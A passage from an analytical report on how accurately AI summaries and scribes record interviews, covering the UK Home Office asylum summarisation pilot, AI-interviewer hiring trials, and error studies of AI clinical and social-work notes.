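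*Studies of the Structured Behavioral Interview* (Motowidlo, Carter and colleagues, 1992) comes closest to testing summaries. Three doctoral students rated audiotapes and written summaries of 146 interviews for management and marketing jobs. According to Thakur, the students' ratings predicted performance, partly through information that the face-to-face interviewers' ratings had missed, while the interviewers' ratings added nothing to the students'. Thakur doesn't separate what the students learned from reading and from listening, so the validity of the summaries alone is unclear. Still, the result makes it plausible that someone who has only a good record of an interview can judge as well as someone who was in the room.

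### What a noisy summary costs

A simple calculation shows how much validity a summary could lose. Suppose ratings from summaries correlate 0.85 with ratings from the source. Suppose also that the differences are pure noise, so that a summary is as likely to flatter a weak employee as a strong one. The validity of the summary ratings is then the product of the two correlations:

0.85 × 0.42 ≈ 0.36

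The summary reduces the validity of the ratings by 15%. The employer would still do much better with these ratings than with an unstructured interview, which has a validity of 0.19, so a noisy summary of a structured interview may be a better basis for hiring than a perfect transcript of an unstructured one.

The same correlation of 0.85 could also occur with higher validity. Suppose the source is a video, and that charm and accent account for 28% of the variance in the ratings but are unrelated to performance. Ratings based on a summary that removed only their influence would correlate √(1 − 0.28) ≈ 0.85 with the original ratings, but validity would rise from 0.42 to 0.42 ÷ 0.85, or about 0.49.

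A real summary would probably do some of both. If it removed the irrelevant cues but added enough noise to lower validity by 15%, validity would return to 0.42. The table compares these cases, and its last column shows how many standard deviations better than the average applicant the top-rated of five candidates would perform on the job.

| Basis for the ratings | Correlation with source ratings | Validity | Better of two applicants gets the higher rating | Performance of the top-rated of five |
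|---|---|---|---|---|
| The source | 1.00 | 0.42 | 64% | +0.49 |
| A summary that adds noise | 0.85 | 0.36 | 62% | +0.42 |
| A summary that removes irrelevant cues | 0.85 | 0.49 | 66% | +0.57 |
| A summary that does both | 0.72 | 0.42 | 64% | +0.49 |

An employer that checked only how closely summary ratings match source ratings would see no difference between the second and third rows. It would rate the summary in the last row worst, although that summary doesn't lower the average quality of hires. Individual candidates would still gain or lose jobs because of it. The employer needs performance data to tell these cases apart.

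Even performance data may not settle whether a cue is irrelevant. *Can nonverbal cues be used to make meaningful personality attributions* found that interviewers infer personality from a candidate's voice and appearance however structured the interview is, and argues that these cues carry some useful information. Motowidlo and Burnett offer two explanations for why students could predict performance from silent video. Appearance and manner may reflect traits that make someone a better manager, or supervisors may misread them just as interviewers do. In the second case, a charming employee gets high interview and performance ratings without doing better work. A summary that left out the charm would then appear to make interview ratings less valid, even though it removed an error that interviewers and supervisors share. Measures that don't depend on a supervisor's opinion, such as missed appointments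 at Dana's clinic, would help to show which explanation is right.

Noise in a summary also does more harm when several people read it. Motowidlo and colleagues estimated the reliability of ratings between interviewers at 0.64. At that level, averaging the ratings of three people who each judge the source independently would raise validity from 0.42 to about 0.48, because some of their errors cancel out. If all three instead read the noisy summary from the example, they would share its errors, and the validity of their average would be only about 0.39, lower than that of one person judging the source. A panel should therefore have at least one member who rates from the recording or was at the interview.

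The 0.85 in these examples is an assumption, but an employer could estimate its own figure without waiting for performance data. Two people would rate each interview from the source, and a third would rate it from the summary. Suppose the two source readers' ratings correlate at 0.64 with each other, and the summary reader's ratings correlate at 0.54 with theirs. Dividing 0.54 by 0.64 adjusts for the normal disagreement between readers of the same source and gives about 0.85. The employer would need several hundred interviews for a useful estimate.

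## Field trials in asylum casework and hiring

In a pilot, the Home Office, the British ministry that decides asylum claims, compared real cases handled with and without an AI summary. It found no difference in the quality of the decisions, but the pilot was too small to detect anything but a large one, and staff had removed the faulty summaries before anyone used them. Two research teams have run larger trials in hiring, where AI conducted the interviews and employers mostly got better results, but neither team compared the summaries with the interviews.

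### What the Home Office tried

The Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses a language model to condense the transcript of an asylum interview, which can run to 50 pages or more, into a short document. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), the summary is meant to help officials learn about a case or refresh their memory of it, and they can't decide a claim with the tool alone.

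The pilot ran in two decision-making units for two eight-week periods in 2024. Sixty officials had the tool in the first period and 45 in the second, while 15 worked without it in each period. The officials logged their own cases, 334 with the tool and 95 without. Those with the tool spent 23 minutes (32%) less reviewing each transcript, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72.

Technical specialists read every summary before an official could use it. They rejected 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead in the usual way. The tool runs on GPT-4o, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 investigation by Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation that wants the tool suspended. In the OmniCSEval benchmark, GPT-4o left out almost two-thirds of the key facts in meetings, so a 9% rejection rate is surprisingly low. Either the Home Office's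 instructions to the model produce much fuller summaries, or the specialists rejected only summaries with errors they considered serious. Outsiders can't check, because the Home Office has not published the instructions.

Only 26 officials answered a survey after the first period. Of these, 77% said the summary helped them understand a case quickly and 65% wanted to keep using it, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information. The Home Office also reports that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. This is probably six of the 26 officials, since all four percentages correspond to whole numbers of people out of 26. A survey after the second period got six replies, and the Home Office left them out.

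In interviews, some officials said they saved little time because the summary did not show where in the transcript each point came from. The designers had left out references to keep the pilot technically simple. This also made errors harder to find, since an official who doubted a statement had to search the transcript for it.

### How large an effect the pilot could have missed

Reviewers checked a sample of decisions from both groups under the Home Office's normal quality assurance system. They upheld a similar share in each group, and none of their reasons for faulting a decision concerned the tool. The Home Office concluded that the tool "did not impact on decision quality", but this evidence is too weak to support that conclusion.

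The evaluation doesn't report the sample size or the share of decisions that reviewers upheld. If they checked all 429 logged cases and upheld 80% of the decisions made without the tool, they could have reliably detected a drop only if they upheld about two-thirds or fewer of the decisions made with it. With a smaller sample, the drop would have had to be larger.

A comparison of the decisions themselves has the same weakness. Suppose officials normally grant half of all claims. With 334 cases in one group and 95 in the other, the standard error of the difference between the two grant rates, which measures how much it varies by chance, is:

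√(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/334 + 1/95)) ≈ 0.058, or 5.8 percentage points

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the true difference must be about 2.8 times the standard error:

2.8 × 5.8 ≈ 16 percentage points

If the summaries lowered the grant rate from 50% to 45%, officials would refuse 50 more people in every 1,000, and the pilot would have had about a one-in-seven chance of detecting the change. The Home Office would need about 1,570 cases in each group to detect a five-point difference reliably. These figures are optimistic because they are calculated as if every case were independent, but each official decided several cases and some officials grant more claims than others.

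The Home Office compared outcomes for the most common nationality and found no significant difference, but that comparison used even fewer cases. If a third of each group had that nationality, only a difference of about 28 points or more would have been reliably detectable. According to the evaluation, the pilot was too small to test fully for differences across other characteristics.

The grant rate can also stay similar when many individual decisions change. If the summaries changed 10% of decisions, half from grant to refusal and half the other way, about 33 of the 334 claimants would get a different answer, but the grant rate would stay the same. The quality review might not reveal this either, because a reviewer could accept either a careful grant or a careful refusal in a close case. To find the changed decisions, a second official would have to decide the same claim from the transcript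 without seeing the summary.

The two groups may also have differed from the start. The Home Office chose the units because they were available, and the evaluation doesn't describe randomly assigning officials to the groups. If more experienced officials got the tool, their skill could have hidden some of its harm and explained some of the time saved. In a separate pilot of a tool that searches country policy, the Home Office checked that both groups had a similar mix of nationalities and reasons for claiming asylum, but it reports no such check for the summaries.

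Removing the faulty summaries also caused a problem that a larger sample would not fix. Suppose a faulty summary changes the decision in 30% of cases and a sound one never does. If 9% of summaries are faulty, unfiltered use would change 2.7% of decisions. The pilot would have found no effect, because no official received a summary that the specialists had identified as faulty. Its results apply to a tool only when an expert checks every summary.

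The Home Office also interviewed 11 officials, and none thought that the summary had influenced their decisions. This is weak evidence, because people often can't tell what has influenced them, and officials can't report the effect of an omission they didn't notice.

### Whether reading the transcript solves the problem

The Home Office's main reply to critics is that nobody decides from the summary alone. *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a written answer to Parliament by the minister Alex Norris on 28 April, says that officials must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding a claim. If they do, they can use the transcript to correct an invented fact or supply a missing one, a protection that the hiring manager in Dana's case lacks.

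In *AI in Asylum Decisions*, Alsherif and Deen (2026) object that officials don't have to verify the summary against the transcript, so the quality of the check depends on the individual. They also argue that the summary shapes what an official sees in a case, and that having a human sign the decision does not change this. Alsherif works for Open Rights Group.

The objection is partly right, because reading a transcript is different from checking a summary against it. Suppose a claimant says he was arrested "in March, I think, or maybe later", and the summary says that police arrested him in March. A court document gives the date as May. An official who remembers the claimant's words will see no contradiction, but one who read the transcript three weeks ago and has just refreshed her memory from the summary may conclude that he changed his story.

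It isn't obvious how the summaries save 23 minutes if officials still read the whole transcript. Officials may read faster when they already know the outline of a story, or they may use the summary in place of a second reading before writing the decision. In the second case, they rely on the summary when their memory of the transcript has faded. The evaluation doesn't separate first readings from later ones. The Home Office could learn more by recording how long each transcript stays open and at what stage of the case.

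Reading the full text may not undo the effect of a slanted summary. In the University of Washington's hiring experiment, people could read every résumé and still adopted the preferences of a moderately biased AI. An asylum official who has just read that a claim is "vague on dates" may notice every vague date in the 50 pages that follow.

### The rollout in 2026

The Home Office had intended to launch the tool in January 2026, according to Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026). On 20 April it was still not in operational use. That day the minister answered a question about error rates in an earlier answer, also titled *Asylum* (Norris, 2026). He cited the pilot's 9% and 23% and said that the Cabinet Office's Evaluation Taskforce had agreed the methods. The 23% measures how confident users felt, which is not an error rate because an official can be confident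 in a bad summary, particularly one that leaves something out.

The tool went live on 27 April. The next day, Norris answered a question about how the Home Office would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching officials. He pointed to regular quality checks on interviews and decisions, and said that the department was setting out a feedback system like the one for the policy search tool, which has an inbox for reporting errors. He did not mention the specialists who had read every summary in the pilot. Officials can report only the errors they notice, so they will report an invented arrest more often than one the summary left out.

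The Home Office no longer seems to check most summaries before use. Every summary in the pilot received expert review, but Open Rights Group found that the department's experts had checked only 0.3% of those generated between April and July. The group opposes the tool, but its investigation draws on eleven written parliamentary questions, two ministerial letters and six responses to freedom of information requests, so its opposition is a reason for more caution about its conclusions than about this figure.

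The group also reports that spot checks found a higher error rate than the pilot did. This is weak evidence that the tool has got worse, because apparently so few summaries were checked. If the tool wrote 10,000 summaries in those months, checking 0.3% of them would cover 30. With the pilot's error rate of 9%, a sample of 30 would contain three or more faulty summaries, or at least 10%, about half the time. Even an unchanged error rate would do more harm now than in the pilot, because faulty summaries are no longer removed.

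The legal dispute has not yet led to a publicly known ruling on the tool. In March 2026, Open Rights Group published an opinion it had commissioned from three barristers, who concluded that the Home Office's use of the tools was probably unlawful. The group's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful* names them as Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson. The Electronic Immigration Network, a British information service on immigration law, lists procedural fairness, data protection and equality among the duties at issue. Open Rights Group says the opinion opens the way for asylum applicants to bring challenges. Applicants may find this difficult because the Home Office doesn't tell them when it has used AI to summarise their interviews, which also leaves them no chance to correct the summary.

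An official inspection of the Home Office's asylum tools may come first. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) relays WIRED's report that the borders and immigration inspector had asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing next year's topics. The inspector would not confirm any topic but recalled finding a year earlier that the effectiveness and reliability of one of the tools "were varied".

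The Home Office told WIRED that it regularly monitors the tools and had already committed to publishing updated evaluations. A new evaluation could draw on thousands of cases, but it would lack a comparison group if every official now uses the tool. The department could create one by withholding the summary in randomly selected cases. Those claimants would lose nothing they are entitled to, because the official must read the transcript anyway.

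### Recruiters who had the full recording

The first hiring trial took place at PSG Global Solutions, a firm that recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications received between March and June 2025 to three groups. In the first group, 40,103 applicants were assigned an interview with an AI voice agent. In the second, 13,557 were assigned an interview with a human recruiter, and in the third, 13,396 could choose between the two. The AI and the recruiters followed the same structured guide, and a full interview took 10–20 minutes. In every group, human recruiters decided who got an offer.

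The table gives the results for the two groups that had no choice, as a share of all applications.

| Outcome | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed a month after starting | 4.62% | 5.42% |

All three differences are too large to be explained by chance. Among applicants who could choose their interviewer, 78% picked the AI, and they had slightly lower test scores than those who picked a person. Including applicants who had a choice in the comparison would therefore have mixed the effect of the interviewer with differences between the applicants.

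The later outcomes make it unlikely that the whole explanation is recruiters lowering their standards for applicants interviewed by AI. About 56% of the offers made after AI interviews led to a hire who was still employed a month after starting, compared with 53% of the offers made after human interviews. The 2026 version of *Voice AI in Firms* adds that the productivity of the people hired did not decline.

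Recruiters based their decisions on the audio recording, the full transcript and the applicant's scores on a 30-minute test of English and analytical skills. The process did not include an AI summary. Each recruiter rated the interview from 1 to 3 and wrote a short justification, so the recruiters did any summarizing themselves.

The trial does offer evidence on a related question, whether someone who missed a conversation can decide well from a complete record of it. Recruiters in the human group judged interviews they had conducted themselves. Those in the AI group judged interviews they had not attended, and their decisions turned out at least as well. This is encouraging for employers whose hiring managers aren't on the call, though the interviews were short and for entry-level jobs. The AI interviews also covered more topics, a median of nine compared with five, which may have made up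 for something the recruiters lost by being absent.

Recruiters gave less weight to interviews they had not conducted. Among applicants who came in person, an interview rating one standard deviation higher raised the chance of an offer by 9.1 percentage points after a human interview but only 4.4 points after an AI interview. The weight on the language test rose from 10.8 points to 13.6. Adjusting for the recruiter, the job and the applicant's characteristics narrowed the gap in the weight on interviews, to 10.0 points after a human interview and 7.1 after an AI interview. Managers might similarly discount AI summaries and rely more on test scores or the résumé. A bad summary would then do less damage, but a candidate like Dana, whose strengths show mainly in conversation, would also gain less from a good interview.

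The recruiters also took longer to decide. Among people hired after a remote interview, the median time from first contact to an offer was 6.7 days with the AI and 2.6 days with a human interviewer. The AI reached applicants only a few hours sooner. The backlog had moved from interviews to the review of recordings. Summaries are an obvious way to speed up that review, but an employer that added them could not assume it would still get the benefits seen in this trial. After the study, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the firm.

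### Recruiters who had ratings instead of the conversation

*Better Together* reports two trials at micro1, a recruitment platform with which two of the four researchers are affiliated. The larger trial involved applicants for a junior web developer job. The paper's first version counted about 37,000 applicants, and the current version counts 34,493 after excluding people who applied more than once. The platform invited 25,536 of them to a 30–40 minute AI interview and sent the other 8,957 through ordinary résumé screening.

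Recruiters chose 35 finalists from each group, and a hiring manager interviewed them without knowing which group each came from. In the AI group, 19 finalists passed (54%), compared with 12 in the résumé group (34%). With so few finalists, a gap of seven people is not strong evidence. When the researchers shuffled the group labels at random, a gap at least that large appeared about 15% of the time.

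The two groups of finalists also came from different pools. Only a quarter of those invited completed the AI interview, and in practice recruiters ignored the rest. Those who completed it may have been more eager to find work. Five months later, 21% of those who had completed the interview but failed it listed a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 16% of those who had never completed it. Some of the improvement could therefore come from requiring 40 minutes of effort, rather than from what the software wrote about the answers.

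The second trial avoids this problem. It used 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs who had all already completed the AI interview. Half were assigned to recruiters who saw the résumé and an automated résumé score, and half to recruiters who also saw a report on the AI interview. Of the finalists chosen with the report, 46% passed the final interview, compared with 29% of those chosen without it. After adjusting for the mix of jobs, the difference was 17.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 8.5 points. The report probably helped, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

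The report rates each skill as "Not Familiar", "Junior", "Mid-level" or "Senior". It also includes an overall score out of 100, a score from cheating-detection software, and a link to the video and full transcript. *Better Together* notes that recruiters typically don't use the link. According to the paper's first version, however, recruiters inspected the report, the video and the transcript before deciding. That version also said they worked without the résumé score, but the current version says they saw it.

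If the current account is right, these recruiters based their choices on a handful of ratings, which preserve less of the conversation than any of the three summaries of Dana's answer. A report that rates her "Mid-level" in project management has no place for the text reminders, which a prose summary could include, and its readers can't tell which answers produced the rating.

The ratings changed whom recruiters chose. Among finalists chosen without the report, 23% had ratings of at least "Mid-level" in every skill. The share was 25 percentage points higher when recruiters had the report, and the finalists' résumé scores were on average 5.6 points lower. Recruiters followed the report even where it conflicted with the résumé, so errors in the ratings would also have affected their choices.

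To check the ratings, an independent developer read 60 transcripts from the larger trial and judged whether each candidate had shown any skill in each of the three technologies the job required. The developer agreed with the AI on 173 of 180 judgements, and the AI had been too generous in the other seven. This is good evidence that the software can recognise someone who knows nothing about a technology. But the platform's pass mark required "Mid-level" in all three, and the check did not test whether the AI could tell "Mid-level" from "Junior". A candidate rated below "Mid-level" in any of the three could miss the shortlist without anyone reading the transcript.

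The report may matter most for candidates with little else in their files. The researchers trained models on past candidates from the platform to predict who would pass the final interview. For junior jobs, the chance that a model would rank a successful candidate above an unsuccessful one rose from 62% to 79% when it could use the AI's ratings. For other jobs, it rose from 78% to 86%. If recruiters respond to the ratings in the same way, the report's accuracy matters most for junior candidates.

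### Why better hires don't isolate the effect of a summary

The table sets out what the decision-makers could consult in each trial.

| Trial | With the AI tool | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Home Office | AI summary and transcript | Transcript |
| Jabarian and Henkel | Recording and transcript of an AI interview, test scores | Recording and transcript of an interview they had conducted, test scores |
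| *Better Together*, four jobs | Résumé, résumé score, AI report | Résumé, résumé score |
| *Better Together*, junior developer | Résumé, résumé score, AI report if the applicant finished the interview | Résumé, résumé score |

To measure distortion, a trial would need to have one group decide from summaries and another from the original records of the same interviews. None of the trials did this. The Home Office trial came closest, but officials in both groups had the transcript.

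The hiring results depend on how much the interview draws out, how much of that the record keeps, and how well the recruiter uses the record. A large gain from the interview can hide a loss in the record. In the trial with four jobs, recruiters who saw the report picked finalists with a pass rate of 46%. If a third group had read the full transcripts and reached 55%, the report would have lost a good deal of useful information, though it would still have been much better than no interview. If that group had reached only 40%, the ratings would have helped recruiters by sparing them distractions. The published results are compatible with either outcome.

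The outcomes also measure job performance only indirectly. Passing a second interview shows that another interviewer agreed, and interviews predict performance only modestly. Staying for a month matters to a call centre with high turnover, but an operations manager could perform badly for much longer than that before being dismissed.

With one change, Jabarian and Henkel's design could measure how AI summaries affect hiring. The firm would randomly split the applicants interviewed by AI, giving recruiters the recording and transcript for one half and only an AI summary for the other. All applicants would have the same kind of interview, with no recruiter present. With about 20,000 applications in each half, the trial could reliably detect a fall from 5.4% to about 4.8% in the share of applicants who were hired and still employed a month after starting.

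## What studies find in records already in use

In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) had physicians check 356 AI notes of their own consultations. In 5.3% of the notes, the physicians found an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. The Home Office's asylum pilot had specialists to remove faulty summaries, but in ordinary use that job falls to the recruiter, social worker or doctor who held the conversation. Studies of all three professions suggest this checking is uneven. None of the studies measured how many decisions the uncorrected errors changed.

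### What recruiters described and what researchers concluded

The recruiters Surati and colleagues interviewed rarely went back to the transcripts behind their AI summaries. One said that because the software summarises her interviews, "I don't have to do anything." She also said of her hiring decisions, "I'm the deciding factor, right?"

Surati and colleagues conclude that generative AI has become an "invisible architect" of hiring. It writes the job descriptions, interview questions and scoring rubrics, then selects what the hiring manager learns about each interview. Most participants would probably reject this interpretation, and part of the disagreement is about what counts as deciding. The recruiters are right that people still choose the candidate, but the software does some of the deciding if that includes choosing which facts the manager sees. One recruitment director came close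 to accepting this broader definition when he said that AI helps to make decisions because "you are going to lean on it" for information.

In the study's most concrete example, another director's team scored candidates with an AI-written rubric that nobody had reviewed. The seventh item didn't belong, and the team ended up with inappropriate rankings. A false line in the middle of an interview summary could go unnoticed in the same way, though the study doesn't document a case.

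The sample was also unusual, because only 19 of the 560 people the researchers messaged took part. They found three more through acquaintances and referrals. Three of the 22 withheld details of their work because of company policy, and the rest described their habits from memory. The researchers did not compare any summary with its interview, so the study can't show whether a different summary would have led to a different hire.

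### Invented warnings in social work records

The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 39 social workers and managers in 17 local authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025. In the Institute's report, *Scribe and prejudice* (Parker, 2026), social workers said that AI tools had invented signs of suicidal thoughts and that some of the output was "gibberish".

Gibberish is less dangerous than a false sentence about suicidal thoughts, because anyone who reads gibberish can see that something went wrong. The false sentence looks like a normal case note. A colleague who takes over the case six months later might arrange an urgent mental health assessment because of it, or think the client is hiding something when she says she never felt that way.

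Social workers were nonetheless enthusiastic about the tools. They reported spending less time on paperwork and, like their colleagues in Solihull, giving more attention to the person they were speaking with. A fair evaluation would weigh these benefits against the errors.

The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes the study's finding that social workers take full responsibility for what the tools produce, but that their views of the tools' reliability, and of what human oversight involves, "vary significantly". Two colleagues could therefore both say they review every summary, even if one checks it against her own notes and the other skims it for typing errors.

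Councils may not notice when staff skip checks, because a council that measures only the hours saved will count a skipped check as an improvement. According to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*, the Ada Lovelace Institute called current approaches to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch". Government Transformation's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges caution over AI scribe use in social care* adds that councils put efficiency savings ahead of evidence about the effect on vulnerable people.

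The interviews show that these errors happen, but 39 people's recollections can't show how often. An invented warning is also more memorable than a missing sentence about a client's hearing loss, so interviews like these are more likely to uncover inventions than omissions.

### How many medical notes contain errors

The best figures come from medicine, because researchers can ask the doctor who was there or compare the note with a recording. Taylor and colleagues describe a pilot in which 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis volunteered to use an AI scribe in July and August 2024. The scribe produced 7,545 notes. The physicians rated a sample of them for four kinds of error and scored each error's potential for harm from 0 to 5. In the table, serious errors are those scored 4 or 5.

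| Type of error | Notes with the error | Notes where it was serious |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Invented content | 11.5% | 2.5% |
| Real content included or attributed wrongly | 9.3% | 1.4% |
| Bias | 1.1% | 0.6% |

About two-thirds of the notes had no reported problem. Omissions were the most common error, but invented statements were more often serious (9 of 41, compared with 7 of 64 omissions). The serious errors included a false statement that a patient had diabetes and a missing discussion of a CT scan. If 5.3% of the pilot's 7,545 notes had a serious error before correction, that would be about 400 notes.

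The physicians rated the notes from memory, usually on the day of the visit, with a median delay of about four hours. They could not report the omission of anything they had forgotten themselves, so 18% is probably too low. The severity scores are the physicians' own predictions of harm, and nobody followed the patients to see whether their treatment changed.

*Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing* lists two other studies in which omissions outnumbered inventions. Song and colleagues (2025) found one invention and six omissions in 50 notes written with a small model. Grolleau and colleagues (2026) found two inventions and 25 omissions in 100 clinical summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini, the stronger model, did not omit less, but the tasks differed too much to compare the results directly.

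Background noise can also cause errors. In the orthopaedic clinic described in *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care*, physicians marked down 6 of 68 AI notes for critical inaccuracies. In five of the six, the software had inserted unrelated background words or fragments of conversation into important parts of the note. A job interview in an open-plan office would carry a similar risk.

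### The public audit in Ontario

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province had approved 20 AI scribes for its doctors. The provincial purchasing agency gave every vendor the same two simulated consultations, and medical professionals compared the resulting notes with the recordings. All 20 products made at least one kind of error:

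- 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six did so in both.
- 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed.
- 9 invented content, such as a referral for therapy or the statement that there were "no masses found".

The invented statement that there were no masses is particularly worrying because many normal examination notes contain the same statement, so a later doctor could take it as evidence that someone had checked for them.

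The purchasing agency knew about these errors when it approved the products. Accuracy counted for only 20 of 530 points, while having a presence in Ontario counted for 159. A vendor could score zero for accuracy and still reach the pass mark of 371. Vendors signed statements that they had not edited their notes, but they generated the notes offline, so they could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result. The products may therefore do worse in actual use than the test suggests.

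The consultant Will Falk objects that the evaluation took place several years ago and that newer systems are better (Canadian Healthcare Technology, 2026). "Several years" may be an exaggeration, since doctors could not buy from the approved list until April 2025. He is probably right that the systems have improved, so the counts are a poor guide to the same products today. They are better evidence of how little weight a buyer can give to accuracy when choosing products. Two recordings are also too few to estimate any one product's error rate.

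### Why the same notes can have an error rate of 28% or 97%

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial scribes from the summer of 2026 on 142 consultations, which produced 565 notes. Doctors use these products, but the consultations were acted, simulated or invented, so the study involved no real patient's record.

An AI model searched every note twelve times, once for each of eleven kinds of failure and once for anything else. It flagged 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Two models from different companies then read the note and the transcript and tried to refute each of those, and a third model decided when they disagreed. The 618 findings that survived, many of them duplicates, came from 177 notes, or 31.3% of the total. The share falls to 24.8% without invented names, sexes and dates, because a real patient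 record would often have supplied those details.

Several of the errors have close equivalents in job interviews. In one consultation, the note listed an electrocardiogram as done when the patient still had to book it. In another, a doctor offered a choice of two antibiotics and the note listed both as prescribed. When a patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible in the recording, one product listed an allergy to aspirin. If Dana said she had planned to train the receptionists, a similar error would be to record that she had trained them. If the connection dropped while she was naming a qualification, the software might fill one in.

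The 31.3% figure depends heavily on what the reviewers counted as an error. Fox and colleagues retested a sample of the notes with the same model and evidence, and when they changed the instruction from strict to lenient, the share of proposed errors that the model accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Across the standards they tried, the share of sampled notes with at least one error ranged from 28% to 97%. Two vendors could therefore advertise very different error rates for equally good products, and a buyer would have to run both through the same test to compare them.

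Clinicians who checked the results thought the strict standard rejected real errors. A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 accepted findings, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. Together they also judged all 13 rejected findings in their samples to be genuine. Either the true rate is well above 31.3%, or clinicians tend to agree whenever someone tells them there is an error. The samples were too small, and the verdicts too similar, to tell which. Fox works for Composo, a company that runs automated checks on AI output and so benefits if buyers worry about errors, but the team has published its findings and method for others to repeat.

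### Whether clinicians write better notes

Doctors' own notes also contain errors, so a high error rate in AI notes doesn't show that the software made the record worse. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm and colleagues, 2025) compared AI notes with physicians' notes for 97 visits. Evaluators found invented content in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes. The AI software's vendor was behind the study, which makes this unfavourable result more believable. But the physicians wrote from recordings of the visits, and a doctor writing at the end of a busy clinic would probably do worse.

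Two other comparisons had opposite results. Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Reddy and colleagues in which 30 blinded raters scored notes from 11 AI products and 18 people on the same five cases. The human notes scored higher in every respect. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, AI notes of 18 appointments scored 37.1 out of 40, and the clinicians' notes scored 34.6. The AI notes were more thorough and better organised but slightly less accurate (4.67 against 4.83 out of 5).

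Both studies used versions of the same rating scale, and its scores may be unreliable. When Walker and colleagues had 220 emergency department notes rated twice in 2017, the correlation between the two ratings was only 0.07. If raters agree so little, the average of a few dozen ratings can depend on who the raters were.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, by the same team as the audit of three scribes, compared 98 clinician-written notes with their transcripts. AI auditors found at least one material discrepancy in every note, with an average of 10.7 per note in a British collection and 7.1 in an American one. Missing facts were the most common kind in the British notes. No clinicians confirmed these discrepancies, so the averages are probably too high, and a good doctor would leave out some of the missing facts on purpose. The study still gives reason to doubt that human notes were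 faithful copies of the conversation.

These averages don't show that doctors do worse than software, because the auditors judged the doctors' notes by a much broader standard than the one behind the 31.3%. A fair comparison would require the same strict panel to judge both. Even that comparison might not apply to recruiters' notes, which are often shorter than doctors' notes and follow no professional format.

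### What human reviewers catch

Officials often answer worries about errors by pointing to human review. According to CP24 (2026), the Ontario minister responsible for procurement responded to the audit by saying that doctors make any final decisions on prescribing. But a doctor may make that decision at the next appointment, using a note that contains the wrong drug.

Reviewers are more likely to catch an invented statement than an omission. They can see an invented statement on the page and may find it odd, but to catch an omission they have to remember what the person said and notice that it is missing. Their memory also fades. Dana's recruiter might remember the text reminders an hour after the interview, but after six more interviews that week she may remember only that the booking project went well. A summary without the reminders will then seem complete to her.

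The best experiment on review tested whether physicians caught errors that researchers had planted in some AI-drafted replies to patients' online messages. The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises this 2025 study by Biro and colleagues. On average, physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. epocrates reports that 13–15 participants failed to deal adequately with the errors.

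The physicians caught omissions about as often as false statements, roughly a quarter to a third of each, which seems to contradict the argument that omissions are harder to see. But a doctor answering a written message has the question on the screen and knows from training what a safe answer should include. A recruiter has no such list for Dana's interview, and nothing in front of her mentions text reminders. The experiment is stronger evidence that reviewers miss many errors than that they miss every kind equally.

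Reviewers did better with an older technology. *For the record* (2026), a review of voice technology in dentistry and other healthcare, cites a drop in significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people reviewed notes produced by speech recognition. Misrecognised words often make a sentence read strangely, which helps reviewers notice them. AI notes read fluently even when they are wrong, and the review warns that omissions are harder to spot. It also puts editing time at 4.5 minutes per note, or an hour and a half a day for a doctor with 20 patients.

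Fox and colleagues also cite a vendor's study of 385 consultations in five countries. An automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the AI notes, while clinicians without help found them in 6.2%. The clinicians may have missed three-quarters of the faulty notes, or they may have considered many of the flagged errors too trivial to count, and both explanations are probably partly true.

Physicians vary widely in how much they edit the notes. In the Davis pilot, the vendor could supply editing figures for 960 notes. Physicians left 14.9% of them unedited and changed a median of 9% of the words. One physician changed an average of 1.9% of the words, and another changed 69.3%.

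These figures don't measure how many errors the physicians corrected. An unedited note may have needed no edits, since two-thirds of the notes in the quality check had no problem, and a heavily edited one may only reflect a doctor's preference for shorter sentences. The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its importance, because restoring a missing "not" changes only one word. Taylor and colleagues say their health system is now looking at how the editing figures relate to the physicians' ratings, which would make the figures more useful.

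If about 400 of the pilot's notes had a serious error and physicians caught the error in 90% of them, about 40 would remain in patients' records. If physicians caught only a third, as with the online messages, about 270 would remain. The second figure is probably too high, because these physicians had met the patients and knew the notes came from a trial.

The Auditor General of Ontario recommended that software make doctors confirm that they have reviewed each note. This would at least make somebody responsible. But a doctor can click a button without reading the note, and if an employer added the same button to its recruitment software, a click would not show that the recruiter had read the summary.

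### Links to the transcript and lists of missing facts

Officials in the asylum pilot missed having links from each line of a summary to the transcript. Such links should make a doubtful statement quicker to check, but direct evidence that they help reviewers catch more errors is hard to find, and they don't help with omissions.

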